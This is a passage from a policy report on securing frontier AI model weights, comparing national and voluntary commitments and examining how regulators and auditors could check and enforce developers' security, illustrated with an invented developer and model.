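Similar wording can also hide differences. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul ones. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) also finds similar and sometimes identical language, but notes differences in substance. The Chinese text has fuller requirements for data and infrastructure, while the Seoul text concentrates on limits that a company should not cross. The two texts are clearly alike on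 testing and transparency, but not on weights. Zhipu also signed the Seoul text, and so promised to protect its unreleased weights. The other Chinese signatories have not made that promise in the Chinese text.

### Whether companies kept the promise

Wang and colleagues assessed how well 16 companies had kept their promises to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company one point or zero on every indicator. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

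The companies scored an average of 53% overall but only 17% on weight security, their lowest average for any commitment. Three indicators covered weight security: cybersecurity practices, an insider threat detection programme and limits on access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and 11 companies met none. Only Anthropic described an insider risk programme. The paper's results section gives the weight security average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies add up to eight points out of 48, or 17%.

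This average includes companies with little to protect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum earned all eight points, or 44% of the 18 available to them. The other ten signatories included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which are not mainly known for training frontier models. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to a company's role. Meta, a Forum member, scored zero, but at the time it published the weights of its main models.

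The study also measures disclosure rather than security. Marlow could protect M at SL3 and score zero because it published nothing about it, or score two points by describing an access policy that its staff ignore. The companies had not promised to publish their security practices, and they had a legitimate reason to withhold some details. However, at least one company met each indicator, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping attackers. The low scores show how little the public could check 17 months after the first companies signed, but they are not evidence that companies broke their promises.

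By December 2025, 20 companies had made the Seoul commitment to publish safety frameworks and 12 had published them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's list includes ten of the original 16 signatories. The six still not on it ten months after the deadline were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute.

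A published framework may still be of little use. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against their 65 criteria, the scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They cover risk management as a whole, not only the security of weights. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, so developers could improve a great deal by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

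The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code. Companies describe their practices in answer to a common questionnaire, which makes them easier to compare than separately written frameworks. No study appears to have scored these answers on weight security, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. Even a good score would reflect only what companies report about themselves.

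Outsiders can't assess the White House's latest voluntary arrangement, the 2026 review of models before release. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, will see its terms.

### Routes to alignment

Governments could bring these texts closer together without agreeing on a single law. The simplest method is to share definitions. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* proposes a common vocabulary for AI governance and harmonised standards across an AI system's life. For weights, the most useful shared term would be the attacker. A common clause could combine parts that already exist:

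> Each developer shall protect unreleased weights against insiders and OC3 groups, and shall report any theft to its home government within five days of discovering it.

The shared definition would take its asset from the Seoul text, its attacker from RAND and its deadline from the EU code. Each government could still require stronger protection, but "OC3" would mean the same group of attackers everywhere. The definition would not by itself create a duty. If one country required protection against OC3 groups and another only asked companies to report whether they had it, the two countries would still have no common minimum requirement.

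One text can also refer to another. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate international standards, and the EU code calls on them to compare their security with guidance such as RAND's. A reference avoids slightly different copies of the same rule, but it gives a foreign or private body some influence over domestic law. China may prefer to restate an idea in its own terms. Singer argues that Chinese policy concepts need distinctively Chinese roots to have lasting legitimacy. Recommendations from the industry alliance behind the Chinese commitments have previously formed the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A clause on weights in a revised Chinese commitment could therefore lead to a binding rule, even if the clause cited neither RAND nor Seoul.

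Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts an assessment made for another regulator. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a limited version within the United States. Compliance with federal rules would satisfy equivalent or weaker state requirements, but states could still require more. Two countries could apply the same principle to each other's rules.

Recognition could improve security as well as save money, because every assessor who studies a developer's defences can leak them. Suppose five regulators each send an assessor to Marlow, and each assessor has an independent 1% yearly chance of leaking the details. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 4.9%. If all five regulators accepted one assessor's work, it would be 1%. But a careless assessor's mistake would then mislead all five.

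The assessments also have to test the same thing. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will check whether Marlow follows its own framework, but the EU's AI Office needs to know whether Marlow's protections meet its Security Goal. The office could accept the auditor's finding that two people approve every change to the software guarding M, but it would still have to judge whether that is enough to stop an OC3 group. Regulators could therefore start by recognising each other's evidence and leave the final judgement to each country.

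A formal international standard would align the texts most closely, because every law could refer to the same definitions, levels and tests. It would also take longest, and the existing ETSI and ISO documents on AI security do not set a level of protection for weights. A smaller group may be able to do some of the preparatory work. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first shared guidance from a network of ten government bodies, including those of the United States, the EU and Japan. The network, which started in 2024 and does not include China, completed the guidance in July 2026. The guidance covers how to evaluate models, not how to protect weights.

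Copying another jurisdiction's law is probably still the most likely route for states and countries that want to move sooner. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Copying needs no negotiation, but it also spreads a law's gaps, such as SB 53's narrow rule on reporting thefts.

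### One framework for the EU and California

A developer can do some of the work of aligning the texts itself by writing one document for several regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for such a document, based mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53. A key shows which passages come from the EU code, which from SB 53, and which from neither. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either text, and does not believe that it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

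The August 2025 version calls for encrypted weights, limits on unmonitored internal access and protection against insiders. It also requires SL3 before a company develops a model that crosses certain thresholds, such as being able to solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR points out that the EU code does not prescribe these thresholds or measures, so a company that adopts them promises more than the code specifically requires.

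The table compares what the EU code and SB 53 ask for with what a single framework could do.

| Duty | EU code | SB 53 | Can one framework meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how the company protects weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specify which attackers to stop | Yes | No | Yes |
| Let the public read the framework | Summary, only if necessary to assess or reduce risk | Full text, with justified redactions | Yes, with a redacted public version |
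| Explain the security of each model | Full report to the AI Office | No equivalent detail on security | No, the EU needs a separate report |
| Report a theft of weights | Within five days | Within 15 days, if it causes death or injury | No, but one internal procedure can trigger both reports |
| Put the protections in place | Yes | Yes, as published | No, this takes working controls |

A combined framework can create a stronger duty than either text alone. Suppose Marlow writes to the AI Office that its protections will stop insiders and OC3 groups, then publishes the same sentence in California. SB 53 did not require Marlow to name those attackers, but the attorney general can now seek a penalty if Marlow fails to follow its framework. The stronger duty is good for the public, but it gives Marlow's lawyers a reason to keep two documents and make the Californian one vaguer.

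The template also shows how a paraphrase can change a rule. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if at least one open model is more capable. METR's template requires security for models "not inferior to those of at least one" open model. A model that is weaker than the best open model but stronger than an old one is exempt under the EU code. Read literally, METR's wording does not exempt it, because it is not inferior to the old model. METR probably intended the EU's rule. SB 53 has no such exemption, so a company that wants a single framework would be safer leaving the exemption out.

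The August version is inconsistent about SL3 as well. For cyberattacks it calls for measures that meet the SL3 "security goal", while for chemical and biological weapons it refers to SL3 "standards". If a company copied both phrases, an assessor would have to guess whether it had promised a result, a list of measures or both.

### Britain's programme and the Manchester Compact

On 12 October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a programme to develop best practice with developers and other governments. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI hopes the resulting practices could later inform formal technical standards, but it "is not seeking to mandate requirements".

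The programme supports a government commitment that developers should build the most capable systems "securely and with appropriate transparency". That aim could include weight security but does not specifically mention it. The focus on development is promising because a thief may want a model months before its release. To help drafters, the programme would need to produce something more specific than the Seoul text, such as a definition of the attackers to defend against or a test for limits on outgoing data.

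*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Engineers may give more candid help to a voluntary programme, but a developer with poor security can decline to take part.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement on 30 November 2026. Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. None mentions weights. The closest is a phrase under the last aim about keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", which could equally refer to theft or to misuse by customers.

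The other aims could still support a rule on weights. Independent experts could check how developers protect the weights, and developers could be required to report a theft quickly. How many thefts this requirement covered would depend on the definition of an incident, because the narrow one in the American state laws would leave out most thefts of weights. The G20 includes the United States and China, so even a short clause could reach more frontier developers than any law passed so far.

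AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These could add model weights to the compact while its terms are still open. A British statute is further off, because the government is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Members of Parliament want stronger domestic rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British regulation, including a lack of powers to access models and stop dangerous ones. It has no separate heading for stolen weights, although they would fit under the committee's concern about irreversible releases.

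The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a general cybersecurity bill, may affect weights sooner. It would extend existing rules to data centres and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If Marlow kept a copy of M in a British data centre, the bill could require the operator to improve its security and report a break-in, even if no AI law mentioned the weights.

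## Checking compliance and enforcing the requirement

Most of the laws, codes and promises described so far rely heavily on a developer's own account of its security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how other American industries check such accounts and what happens to companies that fall short. They compared security rules for chemical plants, nuclear power, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They also conducted 17 interviews and outlined four governance models for AI. They could not tell which kind of regime protects best, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are.

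### RAND's four models

The last column gives the researchers' own judgement.

| Model | Who runs it | Main checks | Consequence of falling short | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | Inspections, quarterly reports, attack tests by government teams | Fines, suspension of training or deployment, publicity | High |
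| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Outside assessor, regular scans, periodic renewal | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium that includes developers | Outside assessor, regular scans, public register | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Voluntary tests | None | Low |

Only government-enforced standards would cover every developer of high-risk models. The developer with the weakest security may be the most likely to stay out of a voluntary scheme. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations would face the strictest rules, which would combine a fixed list of controls at about SL3 with performance standards at SL3 or SL4.

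The main drawbacks are the cost to developers and the risk that officials fall behind the technology. For example, the Department of Homeland Security set 18 performance standards for chemical plants and reviewed each plant's plan for meeting them, but it went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance. Its authority to enforce the standards expired in 2023.

Mitch and colleagues suggest that fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would reach that cap after two days, while one with $50 billion would take 198 days. Once a fine reaches the cap, only the power to suspend operations would add pressure. Suspending training doesn't protect weights that already exist, so the regulator should also be able to order a company to delete spare copies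 or disconnect a weight store.

Authorisation for federal use could start sooner, because the White House could create it through purchasing rules without a new law. It would apply only to companies that want federal customers. It would also tie the required security level to the sensitivity of the government's data. If an agency used M, the model made by the invented developer Marlow, on personnel records, Marlow would need SL3 at most. If the agency used M on secret intelligence, Marlow would need SL5, although a stolen copy of M would be equally dangerous in both cases. Since no developer can reach SL5 yet, officials would have to leave the top tier empty or start by granting exceptions.

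An industry consortium would know which controls give the most protection for their cost, and developers might be more willing to follow rules they helped write. But the consortium would have to keep the rules lenient enough for companies to join. The American electricity industry ran such a voluntary scheme for years, and some companies did not fully follow it. The industry body asked Congress for legal powers and got them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Similarly, an AI industry group could draft the controls, and a regulator could later make them binding.

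Self-regulation with government help imposes no burden. Agencies would offer standards, intelligence, attack tests and staff vetting to developers that want them. Careful companies would probably benefit most, so this approach would do little to improve security at the weakest company.

In the industries that Mitch and colleagues studied, regulators rarely punish and usually agree on a repair plan first. The proposed AI regime would allow 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones. Thirty days is far too long if the limit on outgoing data fails, since a thief with a fast connection could take all of M in half an hour. The regulator would need to require a temporary safeguard on the first day, such as cutting the store's outside connections.

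### The assessor's tools

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an assessor is in their findings. An assessor could therefore have a high level of assurance that a company's security is very poor. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks or months, relies heavily on what the company says and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the highest level, assessors work continuously and try to detect deliberate deception, which could cost several million dollars a year.

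The assessor first reviews documents, comparing Marlow's published promises with its internal policies, its register of copies and its argument for meeting any attacker-capability target. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a similar review of developers' safety assessments, in which an outsider checks how the company did the work and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. The Forum would let developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Under a legal duty, that freedom would let Marlow steer the assessor away from its worst systems.

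Documents can also be wrong. The US Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive files poorly. The department now requires independent assessments of many contractors.

**Configuration checks** compare the documents with the live system. The assessor can read the setting that caps outgoing data, count the accounts with access to M and attempt an oversized transfer. Automated scans can do some of this at low cost, but the scanners also need testing. Researchers found that some scanners approved for payment-card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. An assessor could guard against this by planting a harmless flaw and checking whether the scanner reports it.

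**Interviews** show how people use the controls. Marlow's records may show two approvals for every software change, but an engineer may explain that the second approver always clicks "yes". Assessors should speak to researchers and executives as well as security staff. Mitch and colleagues also propose letting employees report violations to the regulator in confidence.

An internal audit team could do all three checks more often than an outsider. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists weight protection as a possible audit subject and considers using an in-house team, an outside provider or a mixture. Brundage and colleagues don't think internal auditors are independent enough to provide credible assurance alone, but the auditors' records could save an outside assessor time.

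**Attack tests** check the controls by having a hired team try to break in under agreed rules. The team often combines weaknesses that look minor on a checklist.

**Hardware attestation** is the signed evidence that the Weight Custody Manifest requires from a customer's servers. An assessor could use it to confirm that every machine holding M runs approved software, without trusting Marlow's administrators. Brundage and colleagues include it only at their highest level of assurance, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. At that level, assessors would also take apart sample chips to look for tampering.

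**Continuous monitoring** catches changes between visits. Suppose Marlow switches off its cap on outgoing data for ten days a year. One surprise check on a random day has a 2.7% chance of catching this, and 12 checks on independently chosen days have a 28% chance. An automatic alert would catch it immediately, provided Marlow couldn't switch off the alert as well. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse or drop to a lower grade when the facts behind it change. For M, the alert could be just "cap changed", which reveals little to an attacker who intercepts it.

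The tools suit different kinds of duty.

| Tool | A company's published promises | Control checklist | Attacker-capability target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Finds vague or contradictory promises | Shows which controls should exist | Tests the logic of the company's argument |
| Configuration checks | Confirm precise promises | Confirm that controls exist | Confirm facts used in the argument |
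| Interviews | Reveal promises that staff ignore | Show how staff run the controls | Reveal routes the argument overlooks |
| Attack tests | Test claims about attackers | Show whether controls hold under pressure | Can disprove the claim but not prove it |
| Hardware attestation | Confirms promises about approved software | Confirms some technical controls | Rules out some routes, but not bribery, for example |
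| Continuous monitoring | Shows whether the company keeps a promise all year | Shows when a control lapses | Shows when the argument is out of date |

For a hybrid duty, the assessor can use configuration checks on the default controls. A substitute control also needs attack tests to determine whether it blocks the same attacks as the control it replaces.

### What a failed attack test proves

Suppose Marlow hires ten teams to steal a dummy file from M's weight store, and all ten fail. Assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, p, that the attempts are independent and that Marlow's defences stay the same throughout. The chance of ten failures is then (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

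p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%

Ten failures are therefore consistent with a success rate as high as one in four. After 30 failures, the upper bound falls to 9.5%. The table also shows what each bound would mean if M faced ten real operations a year, each exactly as capable as the tests.

| Failed tests in a row | Upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound for a year with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
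| 10 | 25.9% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Marlow could hardly run enough tests to show that its yearly risk is low. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two to three months, so 30 in a row would take at least five years, and Marlow's systems would change many times in between. Several teams could work at once, but teams with similar training tend to try the same things. If all 30 missed the same hidden flaw, their failures would be little better evidence of low risk than a single team's.

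The 25.9% and 9.5% figures cover only attempts like the ones in the test, so they don't describe a state attacker. Suppose the only way into the weight store is a flaw in its gateway that its defenders don't know about, and each hired team has a 1% chance of finding it in the time available. There is a 74% chance that 30 such teams would all fail, but a state group that already knew about the flaw would get in on its first attempt. A state group could also spend a year on the operation, recruit an employee or intercept equipment on its way to Marlow, none of which a hired team is normally allowed to do.

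A test is much more informative when the attack succeeds. If three hired testers reach the file in two months, Marlow can't credibly claim to withstand an OC3 group with ten people and more time. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that an easy success in a simulated state attack shows that the defences are weak, but a failure doesn't show that a real state would fail. A law should therefore use attack tests to find and fix weaknesses, and should not accept a run of failed attacks as proof that a developer has reached SL4.

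### Finding assessors who can imitate a state

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations evaluating frontier AI safety have only a few hundred full-time staff. Ordinary security testing is a mature industry, but outsiders rarely examine the protections specific to model weights. Testers who can imitate a leading intelligence service are even scarcer, because much of what they would need to know is classified.

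One remedy is to have the government's own attack teams test AI developers' security. Some of these teams draw on classified reports about foreign spies' methods. A realistic test can take months. A team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, spent eight months imitating a state attacker against a civilian federal agency. The NSA and CISA already offer free tests to defence contractors, and Mitch and colleagues propose extending them to AI developers.

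The supply of testing teams is also a problem. If five developers each needed an eight-month test every year, the government would need at least four teams for them alone. Its teams already struggle to keep staff, and CISA's teams lost people in early 2025. Developers may also hesitate to let spies into their networks. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the developer's defenders watch the attack as it happens. This builds trust, but it is a poorer test of whether the defenders would have noticed the attack otherwise.

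The government already examines frontier models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that the federal centre for testing AI had completed more than 40 assessments and had voluntary agreements with every major American developer. Those assessments cover the models, so a developer could take part in all of them without anyone testing the systems that store its weights.

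Brundage and colleagues would expand the supply of private auditors through accreditation, with separate qualifications for subjects such as information security, and by training academic researchers. A lead auditor could hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. Regulators also need enough staff. The US health department's office for enforcing privacy rules has had as few as 60 investigators for more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. There are few enough frontier developers that a small, well-paid staff could know each in detail.

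### Paying assessors without buying their opinion

An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was in effect checking work it had helped design, and it stood to lose a lot of income if it upset its client.

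Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted such conflicts and created a public board to inspect auditors. This is the best-tested remedy, but it has only partly worked. Auditors still depend on their clients, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly found them treating audits as a formality. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a limit on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. Other professions often set this limit at 10% or 15%, which may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers.

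Changing who pays would address the conflict more directly. An insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk, could hire the assessor, or developers could pay a levy into a fund that a regulator uses to pay for assessments. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence yet on how well such arrangements work, so they don't recommend a particular one. An insurer might care mainly about the losses it covers, which could exclude most of the public harm from a stolen model. A levy seems better suited to protecting weights, especially if the regulator also chooses the assessor.

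### Reporting weaknesses without helping thieves

A report detailed enough to be useful would also help someone attack Marlow, so the usual remedy is to write more than one version. The company's board, and sometimes the regulator, gets the full text, while the public gets a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator can settle disputes about what to remove. METR, the non-profit evaluator, has tried part of this by reading the unredacted version of a safety document and then commenting publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

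Regulators can also publish combined findings from several companies. In 2023, the NSA and CISA published the most common security mistakes their attack teams had found in large organisations. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers might guess which company a finding describes, and a regulator may have to delay publication until every company has fixed the problem.

The assessor's access is itself a risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (RUSI, 2026), a British defence think tank's report for which 39 experts were consulted, matches types of access with their risks. It recommends that developers, evaluators and governments agree on shared tiers of access. The report covers model evaluation, where the deepest access can include the weights. An assessor who checks only how Marlow guards M rarely needs to read the weights, because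 a dummy file of the same size will do for most tests. Marlow can also split the most sensitive documents among several assessors, so that no single assessor could describe the whole defence.

### Using intelligence that only governments hold

To judge whether Marlow will withstand the attackers it faces, an assessor needs some idea of who they are and how often they attack. Governments know more about this than companies do but share it poorly. People Mitch and colleagues interviewed complained of irrelevant warnings and too many agencies to deal with. One wanted fewer technical details and more of the broad assessments that help executives decide how much to spend.

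Agencies could give security clearances to some of Marlow's staff, or write short unclassified versions of secret reports. Both have been done before. Google and Microsoft already receive classified intelligence, and in 2023 several agencies warned American companies about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that was targeting essential services. Clearances let agencies share more detail, but a cleared employee can't pass it on to uncleared colleagues who have to fix the problem.

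The regulator could use intelligence without revealing it. It could tell every assessor to assume that any model as capable as M faces, say, two OC4 operations a year. Marlow could then no longer meet its target by assuming that nobody will attack. The figure would still be uncertain, but officials with access to the evidence would have chosen it.

Governments also hold records that can help companies screen for insider threats. Chemical plants once had to check staff against the US list of suspected terrorists, and the checks found at least ten people with possible links to terrorism. A similar service could tell Marlow whether an applicant has known ties to a foreign intelligence agency. It would miss spies the government doesn't know about, and out-of-date records could lead Marlow to reject someone unfairly.

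### Signs that a requirement has failed

Companies and regulators may lower a goal shortly before they have to meet or enforce it. The EU's code of practice dropped SL3 less than a month before the legal duties began. This is a mild example because no company had yet promised to meet SL3.

A change can also be a sensible correction, so the regulator should check whether the company has a good reason for it, such as new evidence about attackers or costs, or is just reacting to an approaching deadline. If Marlow wants to replace "withstand OC4 groups" with "withstand OC3 groups" a month before its deadline, it should have to report how far it was from meeting the old goal. The old goal should also stay in force until the regulator approves the new one.

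Exceptions can become normal when the official process is too slow. FedRAMP had trouble keeping up with applications from cloud companies, and some federal agencies used services that it had not authorised. Marlow could likewise be required to have 50 controls but run only 40 because it keeps renewing "temporary" exemptions from the other ten. An assessor should count the exemptions and record how long each has lasted. A regulator could make exemptions expire automatically and publish each company's total without saying which controls are missing.

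The third sign is a certificate that covers too little. In 2024, an official review found that the US health department's audits were too narrow to judge how well organisations protected electronic health records. FedRAMP leaves a similar gap in AI. Mitch and colleagues note that federal agencies can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services even if the developers' own systems lack the full set of controls. A certificate for weights should therefore list every place that holds a copy and show which ones the assessor examined. If Marlow has seven copies of M and the assessor checked four, customers and regulators should be able to see that on the first page.
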